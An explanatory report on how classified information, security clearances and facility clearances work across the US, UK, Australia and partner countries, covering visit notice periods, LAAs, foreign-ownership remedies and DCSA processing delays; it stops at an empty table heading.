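General security agreements deal only partly with information that belongs to more than one country. The UK-Belgium agreement explicitly covers "jointly generated" information and requires the partners to classify it under the laws of the "Originating Party". The treaty defines that party as the one that provides its information to the other, so if a British and a Belgian engineer write a report together, it is not clear which country is the Originating Party.

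Under the Canada-Japan agreement's rule for contractors, if the engineer's firm uses the Canadian drawing to produce something new, it must give the result the matching Japanese marking and protect it as it protects the drawing. The treaty's limits on disclosure also apply to the new document, so Japan would apparently need Canada's approval before releasing it to a third country, even if Japanese engineers had written nearly all of it. The American and Dutch defence departments have their contractors put both countries' markings on such documents to show later readers that both governments have an interest in them.

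The MISWG template separates background from foreground information, as NATO programmes do. Canada's drawing would be background, so Canada could raise or lower its classification by itself but would have to notify the programme office and the other authorities.

The partners agree in advance on the classification levels for foreground information and set them out in the classification guide. The sonar project's guide might classify the array's outer dimensions as RESTRICTED and its detection range as SECRET. When the engineer writes her installation report, she looks up each element in the guide and marks the report accordingly, without having to consult the three governments.

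If she believes a level is wrong, she can propose a change, but it takes effect only if the programme office and every country's security authority accept it. She may also have to mark a document above the levels in the guide, because a collection of facts can reveal more than each fact does separately. The template allows a higher marking for such a compilation, with the reason stated on the document.

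The participants and their contractors can share foreground information among themselves without separate permission each time, as long as each reader has the necessary clearance and an official need for it. To release it to anyone else, even if it is unclassified, they need the participants' prior written approval. Requests go through the programme office to the officials the partners have put in charge of release.

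Publication takes longer. A contractor who wants to publish foreground information or use it in publicity must first ask the programme office, whose refusal cannot be appealed. If the office agrees, the request goes to the national authorities, who make the final decision. An engineer who wants to speak about the programme at a conference open to outsiders must submit her talk several weeks ahead, along with the conference date and the nationalities of the people attending from outside the programme. Each programme sets the number of weeks, which the template leaves blank.

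A firm that wants to subcontract classified work to another company in its own country asks its national authority to verify that company's facility clearance. If the subcontractor is abroad, the firm also needs permission from the programme office, even when the subcontractor's country belongs to the programme.

### Visits

Engineers on a joint project often need to visit one another's sites. When a visit involves information classified CONFIDENTIAL or above, the visitor's security officer sends a form to the visitor's government, which confirms the clearance and forwards the request to the host government. The host government can refuse for reasons of national security. According to the *Standard International Visit Procedures* (2007) of the Multinational Industrial Security Working Group (MISWG), participants agreed to write this procedure into their national rules, and they use one standard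 form.

The host government must receive the form a set number of working days before the visit. The periods in the 2013 edition of the procedures were as follows:

| Notice required (working days) | Host country |
|---|---|
| 7 | Denmark |
| 10 | Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway |
| 14 or 15 | Finland, France, Luxembourg, Sweden |
| 20 | Australia, Canada, Germany, the United Kingdom and 15 others |
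| 21 | Portugal, Slovenia, Turkey, United States |
| 25 | Poland, Romania |
| 30 | Estonia |

Some of these periods may have changed, but Britain and Belgium, both listed in the table at 20 days, kept that period in the treaty they signed in 2020. Twenty working days is four weeks, not counting the time the visitor's own government takes to process the form. An engineer who finds that a bracket does not fit the hull therefore cannot normally visit the foreign shipyard within a few days to look at it.

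Programmes deal with this mainly through recurring visits. One request covers repeated trips to specified sites for a stated purpose, and the authorisation can last as long as the programme, although some governments review it every year. Britain and Belgium approve lists of regular visitors for up to twelve months at a time. Listed visitors can then arrange dates directly with the host site. An authorisation cannot outlast the visitor's clearance, so a visitor whose renewal is late also loses access to foreign sites.

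An emergency visit has no minimum notice, but the visitor's security officer must first telephone or write to the host site for its provisional agreement, and must justify the visit in writing. Acceptable reasons include a meeting about an official tender and a threat to a contract or to people's safety. The firm can also add a visitor to an existing request or change its dates. Britain and the United States ask for only five working days' notice of these changes.

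The form is normally unclassified, so the engineer has to explain why she needs to see the sonar bay without disclosing anything classified about the sonar. Some host countries ask for additional documents if she will work at the site for a long period.

The UK-Belgium agreement also prevents British sites from requiring SECRET clearances for a partner's CONFIDENTIAL papers. A Belgian visitor cleared only to CONFIDENTIEL may see papers at that level in Britain if she has a need to know.

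### Moving documents and equipment

Outside NATO too, classified documents normally travel through government channels, with special arrangements for urgent cases, according to DCSA's *Arrangements for the International Hand Carriage of Classified Documents, Equipment and/or Components*, a template from the US agency that oversees most cleared contractors. Canada and Japan also specify the packaging. The sender seals the drawing in two envelopes, one inside the other, and writes the classification only on the inner one, so that nobody handling the package can tell its contents are classified. The final recipient signs a receipt and returns it. Canada remains responsible for the drawing until Japan receives it.

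The sonar array may also count as classified information, because someone who examined it could learn how it works. Under the Canada-Japan agreement, it must travel in a sealed and covered vehicle or in packaging that conceals what it is, and its handlers need a receipt each time it changes hands. If it is stored in a warehouse, only people with the right clearance may have access to it.

When a consignment is too large for a courier, the security authorities of Canada and Ukraine write a joint transport plan, which may specify the vehicle, route and escort. Britain and Belgium require their authorities to agree on these points before a large shipment leaves. A programme that expects regular shipments can attach a plan to its security instruction so that its officials don't have to negotiate each shipment separately.

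If classified information goes missing, the MISWG template requires whoever held it to report the loss without delay to the security authority of the country where it happened. A copy goes to the programme office, which informs the other governments. The report must assess how likely it is that an outsider has seen the information. The country that had custody then investigates, even if the information belonged to another partner. If the Canadian drawing disappeared from the engineer's shipyard, Japanese officials would lead the inquiry. Canadian officials would take part only if their own staff or sites were involved, and would otherwise learn the result from Japan.

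## When does a clearance granted in one country count in another?

Belgium and the United States treat a British clearance as evidence that Britain trusts the holder, but it does not become a Belgian or American clearance. Officials there may give the holder's nationality as much weight as her vetting.

### How one government vouches for a person to another

Suppose a Belgian satellite company needs a British engineer for a classified civil contract. Under the UK government's *Vetting process for accessing International Classified Information* (2021), the request to vet her must come from the body placing the contract or from Belgium's security authority, not from her or the company. Whichever makes the request sends the Cabinet Office a letter confirming that she needs a clearance, a form describing the contract, and a form for checking whether she already has one.

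British officials will consider vetting someone for a company's work with Belgium only if an existing agreement or understanding between the two countries covers the work and the person needs access to information classified CONFIDENTIAL or above. They refuse speculative requests and requests for a higher clearance than the job needs. If the company is still bidding, they can vet the person only in exceptional cases, after the foreign authority has confirmed in writing that bidders need access.

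An applicant for British clearance who doesn't already hold one must complete an online questionnaire within 30 days or start again. If she has lived in a country that belongs to NATO, the EU or the European Space Agency, such as Spain, the Cabinet Office can ask that country to check its records, according to its *UK National Security Authority privacy notice* (2018). A British vetting authority then makes the decision, which the Cabinet Office cannot overturn.

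Two British clearances count abroad. The Security Check covers information up to SECRET, and Developed Vetting covers TOP SECRET. When a British clearance holder works on a Belgian contract, the Cabinet Office sends the Belgian authority a security assurance confirming her level. Belgian officials then decide what to release to her for the contract.

If Belgium accepts Britain's clearance of an employee for one purpose, it makes no finding of its own, which matters if she later wants to do other classified work in Belgium. American agencies generally accept one another's clearances. Under 32 CFR Part 117, the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), an existing clearance at the right level normally serves for a new job without further investigation. But a foreigner who works in America on her own government's assurance has no American clearance for a second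 agency to accept. On NATO contracts, DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* requires a separate letter from the contracting authority for every contract a foreign employee supports, and a visit request for each site the letter lists.

Australia goes further towards mutual recognition. The Australian Government Security Vetting Agency (AGSVA) can turn a clearance from another member of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, into an Australian one. According to AGSVA's *Security Clearances for Non Australian Citizens* (2024), the employer must first obtain a citizenship waiver, which requires an exceptional business case. AGSVA then asks the country that issued the clearance to confirm it. The waiver covers one post, so an engineer who changes jobs in Australia needs a fresh review.

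For shorter stays on defence business, AGSVA can recognise a clearance for up to twelve months if it comes from a country that has a security agreement with Australia. Under either arrangement, foreigners still cannot access material marked AUSTEO (Australian Eyes Only). To share such material, the agency that created it can remove the sensitive parts or change the marking.

### Who can be cleared at all?

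A government can only vouch for people it is willing to vet. The United States, Britain and Australia have different tests:

| | United States | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | Required | Not always required | Required unless waived |
| Residence | No fixed minimum for contractors' staff | 3 to 10 years, depending on level, with some flexibility | A "checkable background" |
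| Second nationality | Not a bar in itself | Not a bar in itself | Meets the citizenship test if one nationality is Australian |
| Main route for non-citizens | Limited Access Authorization, up to SECRET | Ordinary vetting, after enough residence | Recognised foreign clearance, or a waiver |

The American rule is the strictest. DCSA states that non-citizens "do not qualify for a security clearance", which excludes permanent residents. An American with a second nationality can still be cleared. *Will Seeking Dual Citizenship Impact My Security Clearance* (2023), an article in the trade publication ClearanceJobs, explains that applying for another citizenship is not disqualifying by itself, but can raise concerns about whether the applicant prefers the other country or is open to its influence.

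British vetters care more about whether they can check someone's past. The Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018) sets the range of three to ten years' residence, but a shortfall does not automatically rule someone out. Individual services can be stricter. In answer to a 2021 freedom-of-information request, the Ministry of Defence said the Royal Navy would not consider applicants from Pakistan, India or Nigeria for clearance until they had lived in Britain for at least five years.

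Britain is more restrictive about whom it will vet when the classified information is not its own. For most international contracts, it will vet only British nationals. For a NATO contract, it will also consider a foreign national who works for a UK-based contractor and has lived in Britain continuously for the past five years. Otherwise, when a foreign employee of a British contractor needs a clearance from their own country, the Cabinet Office forwards the application to that country's security authority.

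Even after vetting, a foreign national may need a partner's written approval to see its classified information. The UK Government's guide to exchanges exempts people who hold British and another nationality from this requirement, provided there is no actual or potential conflict of loyalty.

In Australia, the sponsoring organisation checks the applicant's citizenship, and the Australian Government Security Vetting Agency (AGSVA) decides whether their background is checkable (AGSVA 2025). For most Navy jobs, applicants must account for the previous ten years (ADF Careers, *Navy Security Clearance*). The sponsor can waive either requirement, but AGSVA may still refuse the clearance (AGSVA, *Eligibility and suitability*).

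AGSVA's *Employment screening* gives examples of what could justify a citizenship waiver. The foreigner might be necessary to a critical objective, in a role that no Australian can fill and that the employer cannot redesign to avoid classified material. It also helps if the person is a permanent resident who expects to become a citizen soon. A defence contractor cannot grant a waiver to its own employee. The request goes to a senior Defence official or service chief, and then to Defence's chief security officer.

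AGSVA's guidance is not entirely consistent about who needs a waiver. Its employment screening page suggests that only people without a recognised foreign clearance need one, but its 2024 factsheet requires one before AGSVA will recognise a Five Eyes clearance. The policy behind both has also changed. The latest version came out on 1 July 2026, according to the Australian Government's *PSPF Annual Release* (2026), so an employer would need to check the current procedure.

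### The American exception for non-citizens

A Limited Access Authorization (LAA) allows a non-citizen to see specified classified information without holding a clearance. Part 117 requires contractors to make every effort to keep non-citizens out of jobs that may need such access, so LAAs are supposed to be rare. Applicants qualify only if they have unique or unusual skills that a specific US government contract urgently needs, and if no US citizen who has or could get a clearance is readily available. A senior official at the agency that placed the contract must also approve the LAA.

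An LAA goes no higher than SECRET. Even at that level, it does not cover:

- Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data, two categories of nuclear information
- communications security information, such as encryption keys
- intelligence information
- anything that a US disclosure official has not approved for release to the holder's country of citizenship
- information that the United States has barred from foreign disclosure
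- classified information from a third government, or anything such a government supplied in confidence
- NATO information, unless the holder is a citizen of a NATO country, has a NATO certificate from that country and is working on a specific NATO contract.

The regulation bars holders of a Limited Access Authorization (LAA) from classified information supplied by third governments, which could cause trouble on a joint project. For example, a British engineer with an LAA could not open an American report that contained classified Australian figures. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency is slightly more lenient and allows access if the government that supplied the information consents in writing.

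To apply for a Limited Access Authorization (LAA) for a foreign employee, a contractor first needs either a written decision that the United States can disclose the information to the employee or a State Department export licence, because an LAA does not authorise an export. The official responsible for the contract endorses the application, and the contractor sends it to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) with proof of the employee's citizenship and any foreign clearance certificate. The contractor must also have an approved technology control plan, which sets out how it will keep the employee from accessing information the LAA does not cover.

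If DCSA approves the application, the applicant completes the same questionnaire as Americans. Investigators then investigate to the standard used for TOP SECRET, even though access is limited to SECRET. Applicants who have lived outside the United States in the past ten years may have to fill in extra forms for those countries. Non-citizens cannot get the temporary access that sometimes lets Americans start classified work while the investigation continues.

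DCSA cancels the authorization when the programme ends. If the holder sees classified information outside the authorization's scope before then, DCSA treats this as a compromise, even if the information is only SECRET.

### A British engineer at an American contractor

Suppose a British sonar engineer has Developed Vetting, and her employer wants to second her to an American shipbuilder for a year. Britain would vet her under either of the two possible arrangements, but what the Americans can grant her depends on who employs her.

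If she stays on her British employer's payroll, she goes as a long-term visitor under the usual visit procedure. The shipbuilder may show her only the classified information that the approved visit request covers, and may also need an export authorisation. She receives no American clearance, and a move to another American site would need separate approval.

If the shipbuilder hires her, it has to apply for a Limited Access Authorization (LAA) for her. Her British certificate supports the application, but American investigators still vet her from scratch. The LAA limits her to SECRET information, even though she holds Developed Vetting. She also cannot see the encryption keys for the sonar's data link or intelligence reports on the foreign submarines the sonar is meant to detect.

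Being hired would also limit where she can work, because DCSA prohibits contractors from posting foreign employees outside the United States on programmes that involve classified access. The shipbuilder could therefore be unable to send her to a British yard to work on a British submarine, even if it hired her for her experience with them. A secondment avoids this, since she can return to Britain as her British employer's engineer.

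### A dual national of a member and a non-member state

Another engineer has British and Brazilian nationality and works for a British firm on a joint project with Belgium. Britain vets her and can grant either the Security Check or Developed Vetting. Her Brazilian nationality does not rule out either one, although her vetters will consider whether she has a conflict of loyalty.

Where she has lived may be a bigger obstacle. If she moved to Britain only two years ago, the vetters will have few British records to search. The Cabinet Office could have asked Spain for help, but Brazil is not in NATO, the EU or the European Space Agency, so the usual channel does not cover it. The vetters could turn her down because they know too little about her, even if they find nothing wrong.

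Once Britain has cleared someone with a third country's nationality, the UK-Belgium agreement apparently requires Belgium's written approval before that person can see TOP SECRET papers, but not SECRET ones.

A dual citizen of Britain and Brazil could find it harder to get access for an American job. A Limited Access Authorization (LAA) covers only information that the United States can release to "the country of which the individual is a citizen", and the regulation does not address dual citizenship. A cautious official could insist that the information be releasable to Brazil as well as Britain, which would probably exclude much of what Britain receives. The United States could then refuse her access even though Britain had cleared her without reservation. If she were American and Brazilian, she could apply for an ordinary American clearance and would not need an LAA.

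### A researcher from a non-member state with six years' residence

A Brazilian materials researcher without British nationality has lived in Britain for six years and works for a British contractor. Whether Britain will vet him depends on whose classified information the work involves.

Britain could probably grant him a Security Check for a purely British contract. He has lived there longer than the five years the Royal Navy asked of foreign applicants. Developed Vetting looks less likely, because the Cabinet Office's range for residence goes up to ten years. Even with a clearance, he normally could not see UK EYES ONLY material.

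For a NATO contract, Britain may consider vetting a contractor's Brazilian employee because he has lived in Britain for more than five consecutive years. But a British clearance would not be enough to give him access. His access may also depend on whether Britain would share similar secrets of its own with Brazil, since NATO is unlikely to treat a contractor's employee more generously than an Australian officer on a British naval staff.

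Britain would not vet a Brazilian applicant for the joint project with Belgium, because it vets only its own nationals for such contracts. The Cabinet Office could forward the application to Brazil, but a Brazilian clearance would help only if Belgium was prepared to rely on it and to release the project's classified information to a Brazilian.

The result would be different if he had spent the six years in another country. In the United States, he could get at most an LAA, which would cover only information that the Americans would release to Brazil. In Australia, he would need a citizenship waiver unless he had a foreign clearance that Australia recognised. If the job required ten years of checkable background, AGSVA would also have to verify the four years before he arrived.

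Becoming a British citizen would probably help him most. He would then be eligible for the Belgian project and have a longer British record than the engineer from São Paulo.

### What happens when the holder moves or changes employer?

UK Security Vetting tells applicants that a clearance belongs to the sponsoring authority, not to the individual. When the holder leaves, the sponsor must inform the vetting agency. Her next employer can request a transfer at the same level or a lower one. If she joins a foreign company, that company's security authority has to ask Britain whether the clearance is still valid and transferable. If she moves abroad without a classified job, nobody can sponsor a renewal, because Britain does not vet people speculatively.

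Employees of American contractors can keep their eligibility through some gaps in access or employment. If an employee stays with the same firm but stops needing access, the firm can restore her access later without a new investigation, provided she is still eligible, her last investigation is current and nothing adverse has emerged. If she leaves the firm and loses her eligibility during the break, the government must make a new eligibility decision. If she moves to another company, her new employer checks the date of her last vetting questionnaire. Under DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026), she needs to submit a new one if the last is more than five years old.

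That guidance also ended periodic reinvestigations of contractors' staff. The United States now relies on continuous vetting, in which computers regularly check databases for signs of risk. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, by the RAND researchers Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, lists the subjects checked, including terrorism, foreign travel, crime, credit and suspicious financial activity. People with clearances must also report changes in their own lives and worrying behaviour by others. For an American working in Britain, those reports may matter more than the databases, which are probably less likely to pick up a British debt or arrest.

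Britain depends more on managers and colleagues. Its officials must formally review a Security Check after ten years, or after seven if the holder works for a contractor without a facility clearance. They review Developed Vetting after seven years, and the holder and her supervisor complete a security appraisal every year. According to UK Security Vetting, holders must report events such as an arrest, a new partner or a change of nationality, so a British engineer who becomes an American citizen must report it to Britain.

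When a British clearance holder works for a foreign company or an international organisation, British vetting authorities rely on her employer and the security office at her site to watch for new risks. At an American site, for example, an American supervisor may be the first to notice that she is in financial trouble. The site can stop her access at once, but the British authorities may not know they have a reason to withdraw her clearance until someone there reports it.

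## How does a company or laboratory get cleared, and what happens when it has foreign owners?

Suppose a British sonar company opens a wholly owned subsidiary in Connecticut to supply the US Navy. The subsidiary can hire engineers who already have American clearances, but it cannot show them anything classified until it has a facility clearance. DCSA would normally decide whether to grant one. The agency covers an estimated 90 to 95 percent of the federal government's classified contracts, according to *Industrial Security* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

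In the United States, a "facility clearance" is a finding about a company, and it does not by itself let anyone keep classified information on the premises. The name confuses many newcomers. *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2025), which the non-profit research organisation MITRE wrote for the Pentagon, describes a company that already had the equivalent finding from an intelligence agency. When a military customer asked for its facility clearance, the company did not recognise the term and needlessly repeated the whole process.

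### Getting a clearance in the United States

A government customer or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the subsidiary, which cannot apply for itself. This requirement comes from Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which covers universities as well as companies. The subsidiary must also need access to classified information for a legitimate government purpose. The usual evidence of this need is Form DD-254, which sets out the security requirements of a particular contract.

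The British parent could not get this clearance directly, because only organisations that exist under American law and are located in the United States qualify. A joint venture can qualify if the partners set it up as a legal entity, but not if it exists only as a contract between them.

Next, the subsidiary discloses its foreign ties on Standard Form 328, where it must describe its owners, investors, foreign contracts and suppliers. Firms told MITRE that the version introduced in May 2025 takes 3 to 300 hours of work, with an average of 138. Venture capital firms are especially hard to get details from, so companies often ask them to speak to DCSA directly.

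Three people in the subsidiary must have clearances: its most senior manager, its facility security officer and the official responsible for guarding against insider threats. The last two must be American citizens. In practice the senior manager must be one too, because non-citizens cannot get clearances. The parent could not, for example, send over a British managing director. DCSA can require clearances for other managers or let the company formally exclude them from classified information. It can also choose to grant the company an interim clearance while investigations continue.

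A cleared company needs separate DCSA approval of its safeguards before it can store classified material. Many companies never seek this approval because their staff do all their classified work at government sites or other contractors' sites. One DCSA centre oversees about 5,000 such facilities, roughly 40 percent of the total, according to GAO.

If the subsidiary handles secrets on site, it may need approval for a room, a computer system and a connection to a government network. Some DCSA regions won't consider the system until the room is finished, while others let the two overlap. Intelligence information needs a specially accredited room and system. Fifteen companies told MITRE that approval of such a system took 6.67 months on average, and up to 36 months.

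Companies go through much of this process again when they expand. One large contractor calculated that clearing an additional site took a little over 7 months on average, ranging from 1 to 17 months, although most of the paperwork repeated what DCSA had already approved.

Britain ties the clearance more closely to the premises than the United States does, so many of the 5,000 American facilities that hold nothing classified might not need one under British rules. In the United States, a lead contractor must hold a clearance at least as high as its subcontractors', even if they do all the classified work. For NATO work, British officials, like those of every other member, must also examine a firm's ownership and directors.

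### Why a firm without a clearance struggles to win classified work

The subsidiary needs a classified contract, or at least a bid for one, to justify a clearance, but customers tend to favour firms that are already cleared. One firm told MITRE that it could not get its managers cleared without a DD-254, and that customers often left it off bidder lists because it had no cleared staff.

The Code of Federal Regulations lets a customer sponsor a firm while the competition for a contract is still open. But companies of all sizes told MITRE that officials rarely issue the DD-254 form before they award the contract. Nine interviewees blamed officials' poor understanding of how to prepare it. One firm wrote the form for its customer and still went through four to six drafts over weeks or months.

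A large contractor can sponsor the subsidiary instead, and interviewees thought this was often more efficient. However, large contractors have an incentive to choose subcontractors that already have clearances. Smaller firms also said they accepted lower profit margins under these arrangements and risked exposing their intellectual property to the sponsor. Sixty percent of the universities and colleges that answered MITRE's questionnaire wanted the government as their main or only sponsor.

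The Pentagon has a scheme that lets experts from uncleared companies join discussions classified up to SECRET, but none of the companies MITRE interviewed had heard of it. MITRE suggested extending it so that a few employees of a firm could read a classified tender before the firm had a sponsor, much as NATO's rules for bidders allow.

### When does a company count as being under foreign influence?

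Foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) is the US test of whether foreign interests could affect how a company protects classified information. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a company fails the test if a foreign interest has the power to direct the company's decisions in a way that could expose secrets or harm its work on a classified contract, whether or not the foreign interest uses that power.

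The British-owned subsidiary would clearly fail. A company with only American shareholders could fail too, for example because it owes money to a foreign bank or depends heavily on foreign customers. It might then have to renegotiate the loan or find more business at home.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) considers how sensitive the information is, whether a foreign government owns part of the company, and any record of espionage against American targets. It also considers security agreements with the owner's country, so Britain's agreements with the United States should help a British-owned subsidiary.

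A company that fails the test can still be cleared if DCSA accepts measures to remedy the problem. An expert told MITRE that about 3 percent of some 10,000 cleared companies, or roughly 300, operate under such measures. A new applicant cannot see anything classified until the measures are in place, but a company that already has a clearance can usually keep it while it negotiates in good faith. The British parent might therefore get started sooner by buying a cleared American firm than by opening a new one. That firm would have to notify DCSA when takeover talks began and propose a remedy. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign takeovers, could also investigate the deal.

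### What foreign owners keep and what they give up

The remedy depends mainly on how much control the foreign owner has. The Code of Federal Regulations sets out five main ones:

| Remedy | Owner's position | What the owner keeps | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Cannot elect a director and has no right to a board seat | Its shares and votes | Any access to the company's classified information |
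| Security control agreement | Has a right to a board seat but does not control the company | Its shares, votes and board seat | Unauthorised access; the board must include at least one cleared outside director |
| Special security agreement | Controls the company | A minority of board seats and a direct voice in the business | A board majority and unauthorised access |
| Proxy agreement | Controls the company | Legal title, the financial benefits and, if agreed, a veto over major transactions | Its voting rights and its role in management |
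| Voting trust | Controls the company | The financial benefits and, if agreed, a veto over major transactions | Legal title, voting rights and its role in management |

A board resolution is the lightest remedy. The directors identify the foreign shareholder and its shares, and certify that the shareholder neither needs nor will have access to classified information. They must confirm every year that the arrangement still works.

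The parent owns all of the subsidiary's shares, so the subsidiary would need one of the last three remedies. Under a special security agreement, the parent could appoint some of the directors and argue for a new product or factory. The board would also include outside directors, who must be cleared American citizens living in the United States with no previous ties to either company.

The disadvantage of a special security agreement is that, for owners from many countries, it restricts the company's access to "proscribed information", which includes TOP SECRET material, intelligence information, encryption material and certain nuclear secrets. DCSA normally has to determine that giving the company access is consistent with American national security interests, and for some categories another agency must agree as well. Since October 2020, however, Section 842 of a 2018 defence law (Public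 Law 115-232) has exempted subsidiaries whose parent companies are in the countries of the National Technology and Industrial Base, which include Britain. The sonar subsidiary would therefore not need this determination even if the Navy later wanted it to handle encryption keys for the sonar's data link, although a German-owned competitor normally would.

A proxy agreement brings no such restrictions, whatever country the owner comes from. In return, the parent gives its voting rights to cleared American citizens whom the US government has approved, and they run the company independently. The parent can keep a veto over decisions such as a merger, the sale of major assets or a bankruptcy filing. A voting trust works much the same way, except that the parent also transfers legal ownership of its shares to the trustees.

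For the British parent, this could defeat the purpose of opening the subsidiary. A special security agreement would probably suit the parent better, especially if it wanted American engineers to work closely with its sonar designers in Britain. A proxy agreement would make more sense for the German owner if its subsidiary could manage without much help from Germany and the Navy's most valuable contracts involved TOP SECRET information.

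In exceptional cases, DCSA can grant a limited clearance for a single, narrowly defined contract without any of these remedies. The owner's country normally needs an industrial security agreement with the United States, and the customer must say that access is essential to the work. Managers other than the facility security officer can then be British if Britain vouches for their clearances. Britain could also sponsor the subsidiary for a limited clearance to work only on British secrets.

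### Working under a foreign-ownership agreement

Under any of the remedies except a board resolution, the subsidiary needs a permanent security committee of cleared directors. The subsidiary must also report to DCSA every year and have an approved plan for controlling what foreign employees and visitors can see. DCSA can require it to separate its email and networks from the parent's, and to get approval for any services it shares with the parent. The two companies generally cannot have offices at the same address.

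Some of the controls affect ordinary business. Firms told MITRE that they needed DCSA's approval to link their websites to their parent company's site or to market products jointly with the parent. One company waited 19 months for DCSA to finalise an updated proxy agreement that changed little except administrative details.

Companies can sometimes start work under interim measures, but these are often stricter than the final agreement. One company was barred from dealing with its parent under such measures, which delayed its use of the parent's commercial technology by more than a year. In the same position, the sonar subsidiary might win a contract because of its parent's technology and then be unable to use that technology for more than a year.

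### Checking the clearance of a firm abroad

The British parent could avoid these remedies by making the sonar arrays at its own site in Britain, as a subcontractor to an American firm. The American firm would then need to verify the site's British facility clearance. According to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, the firm sends DCSA the site's name and address, a security contact, the clearance level required and details of the contract, and DCSA then asks the British authorities to confirm the clearance.

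The American firm also needs an export authorisation before it negotiates or awards the contract. The site remains under British law and does not receive an American clearance.

The verification must be renewed every year. DCSA assigns this to the "originating facility", which appears to mean the firm that asked for the check. An American facility clearance, by contrast, remains in effect until DCSA ends or revokes it. On a ten-year programme, the American firm would have to renew its check on the British site every year, even if nothing there had changed.

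### How long does the process take?

MITRE collected evidence from 105 organisations between July and November 2025, using interviews, questionnaires and focus groups. The organisations were 65 defence contractors (12 of them universities or colleges), 5 firms new to defence work, 21 security service providers, and 14 industry councils and consortiums.

MITRE says its findings are based on the experiences of 6,734 companies. That figure is the sum of the 105 participants and 6,629 clients of the service providers and members of the councils. MITRE did not question most of those companies individually, and it may have counted some of them twice, since a company can belong to a council and also hire a security consultant.

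The study identified 74 problems and concluded that few came from gaps in law or basic policy. Most came from the way officials interpreted the rules, the order in which they did things, or how they carried out the procedures. The late DD-254 is one example. Another is DCSA's computer system, which prevents a company that has reported a change, such as a new director, from reporting a second one until DCSA has dealt with the first. Firms said the wait could last from a few days to more than a year, and some now save up changes to report together. DCSA may therefore learn late about a change that affects security.

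MITRE found that reviewing a company's foreign ownership and agreeing on remedies took an average of 40 weeks from submission of Standard Form 328 to final approval. Three interviewees reported waits of about two years and said DCSA had taken a year to ask for more information. Interviewees said a foreign-owned company new to classified work could wait up to three years for its clearance.

The evidence on foreign ownership came from only 21 companies and individuals, 11 of them companies already operating under a remedy. Those with bad experiences may have been more willing to take part. MITRE chose to focus on industry's view and interviewed few officials, so its average cannot replace DCSA's own case records. Companies also cause some of the delay. Officials told MITRE that more than half of first submissions for facility clearances contained errors or lacked information, and industry did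 not dispute this.

DCSA wants to work much faster. Its *Strategic Execution Plan* (2026) sets a target of vetting 90 percent of facility clearance and foreign-ownership cases within 14 calendar days of receiving the package, and the rest within 30. The agency also aims to put any necessary remedy in place within an average of 45 days, counted from when it learns that a customer has selected the company or when it makes a decision about the risk.

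Forty weeks is 20 times the 14-day target, but the two figures may measure different things. MITRE's average includes the time companies spent correcting their forms. DCSA has not explained whether its 14 days would restart after it returned an incomplete package. If they did, the agency could meet its target even while a company waited months.

The plan also relies on a new computer system, which DCSA intends to have fully in use by the end of September 2027. GAO found that DCSA had not continuously consulted the regional staff and military officials who will use it, and warned that the new system could have some of the old one's problems.

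Staffing may be a bigger obstacle. In the 2025 fiscal year, DCSA had 479 people working on industrial security, 76 more than the year before. They oversaw more than 12,500 cleared facilities and completed 4,634 security reviews. At that rate, each facility would get a review about once every 2.7 years, whereas Pentagon guidance generally calls for one every 12 or 18 months. In 2023, DCSA recommended adding 436 people to its field operations over several years. By September 2025, the Pentagon office responsible had not adopted any of its proposals.

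If DCSA moved reviewers to new applications, it could clear companies sooner but would have fewer people to inspect them afterwards. Its officials told GAO they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for every year a review is late. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's four recommendations, which included better tools for analysing regional risks and more consultation on the new system.

The workload is also likely to grow. A law from the 2020 fiscal year extends foreign-ownership checks to many unclassified defence contracts worth more than $5 million. The Pentagon had not yet implemented it when MITRE did its study, and the people it interviewed feared the law would overwhelm DCSA.

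DCSA does not appear to publish the average time it takes to process a facility clearance, so outsiders cannot tell how close it is to its targets. It plans to publish a customer-satisfaction dashboard by the end of March 2027, but has not said whether this will include waiting times.

### A contract timeline for a foreign-owned bidder

Suppose the sonar subsidiary bids for a SECRET contract that requires it to store drawings and use a classified computer system on site. It has no clearance and proposes a special security agreement. The table shows what it could expect at each stage. "Measured" refers to averages from MITRE's survey, and "reported" refers to estimates or individual cases from participating firms.

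| Stage | Duration | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sponsor and obtain a DD-254 | No reliable figure | Unknown |
| Gather information for Standard Form 328 | Many months to a year | Reported |
| DCSA vets the package | 14 days for 90% of cases, 30 days for the rest | Target |
| Submission of Standard Form 328 to final approval | 40 weeks on average | Measured |
| Clear the key managers | Depends on waiting times for personnel clearances | Measured separately |
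| Put the remedy in place | 45 days on average | Target |
| DCSA signs the final agreement | Several months to more than two years | Reported |
| Approve storage on site | No reliable figure | Unknown |
| Approve a SECRET computer system | No reliable figure | Unknown |
| Connect to the Pentagon's SECRET network, if needed | More than a year in some cases | Reported |

The subsidiary cannot simply add these durations, because some stages overlap. For example, its managers can go through vetting while DCSA examines its ownership, and the 40-week average probably includes some of the time spent negotiating remedies.

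If the subsidiary submitted its form on 4 January 2027 and DCSA met its targets, vetting could finish by 18 January. The remedy could be in place by about 4 March, provided the 45 days began as soon as vetting ended. With a 40-week wait, final approval would come on 11 October. Both timelines leave out the months of preparation before submission and the later approval of the storage and computer system. A Navy customer that needed the sonar that summer would have good reason to choose a competitor that already had its clearance.

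## How long do personnel clearances take, and how much of the wait comes from crossing borders?

A new engineer at an American contractor waits on average about eight months for a Top Secret clearance from her own government, or six and a half for a Secret one, before any foreign authority is involved. If she then has to visit a British shipyard, the notice Britain requires adds four weeks. Other cross-border steps, such as checking the years an applicant spent abroad, may add much more, but the American, British and Australian figures do not count them separately.

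### Contractors in the United States

DCSA presented its latest figures for contractors on 2 September 2026 to the National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC), where officials and firms discuss the rules for classified work. ClearanceJobs reported the average number of days at each stage:

| Stage | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
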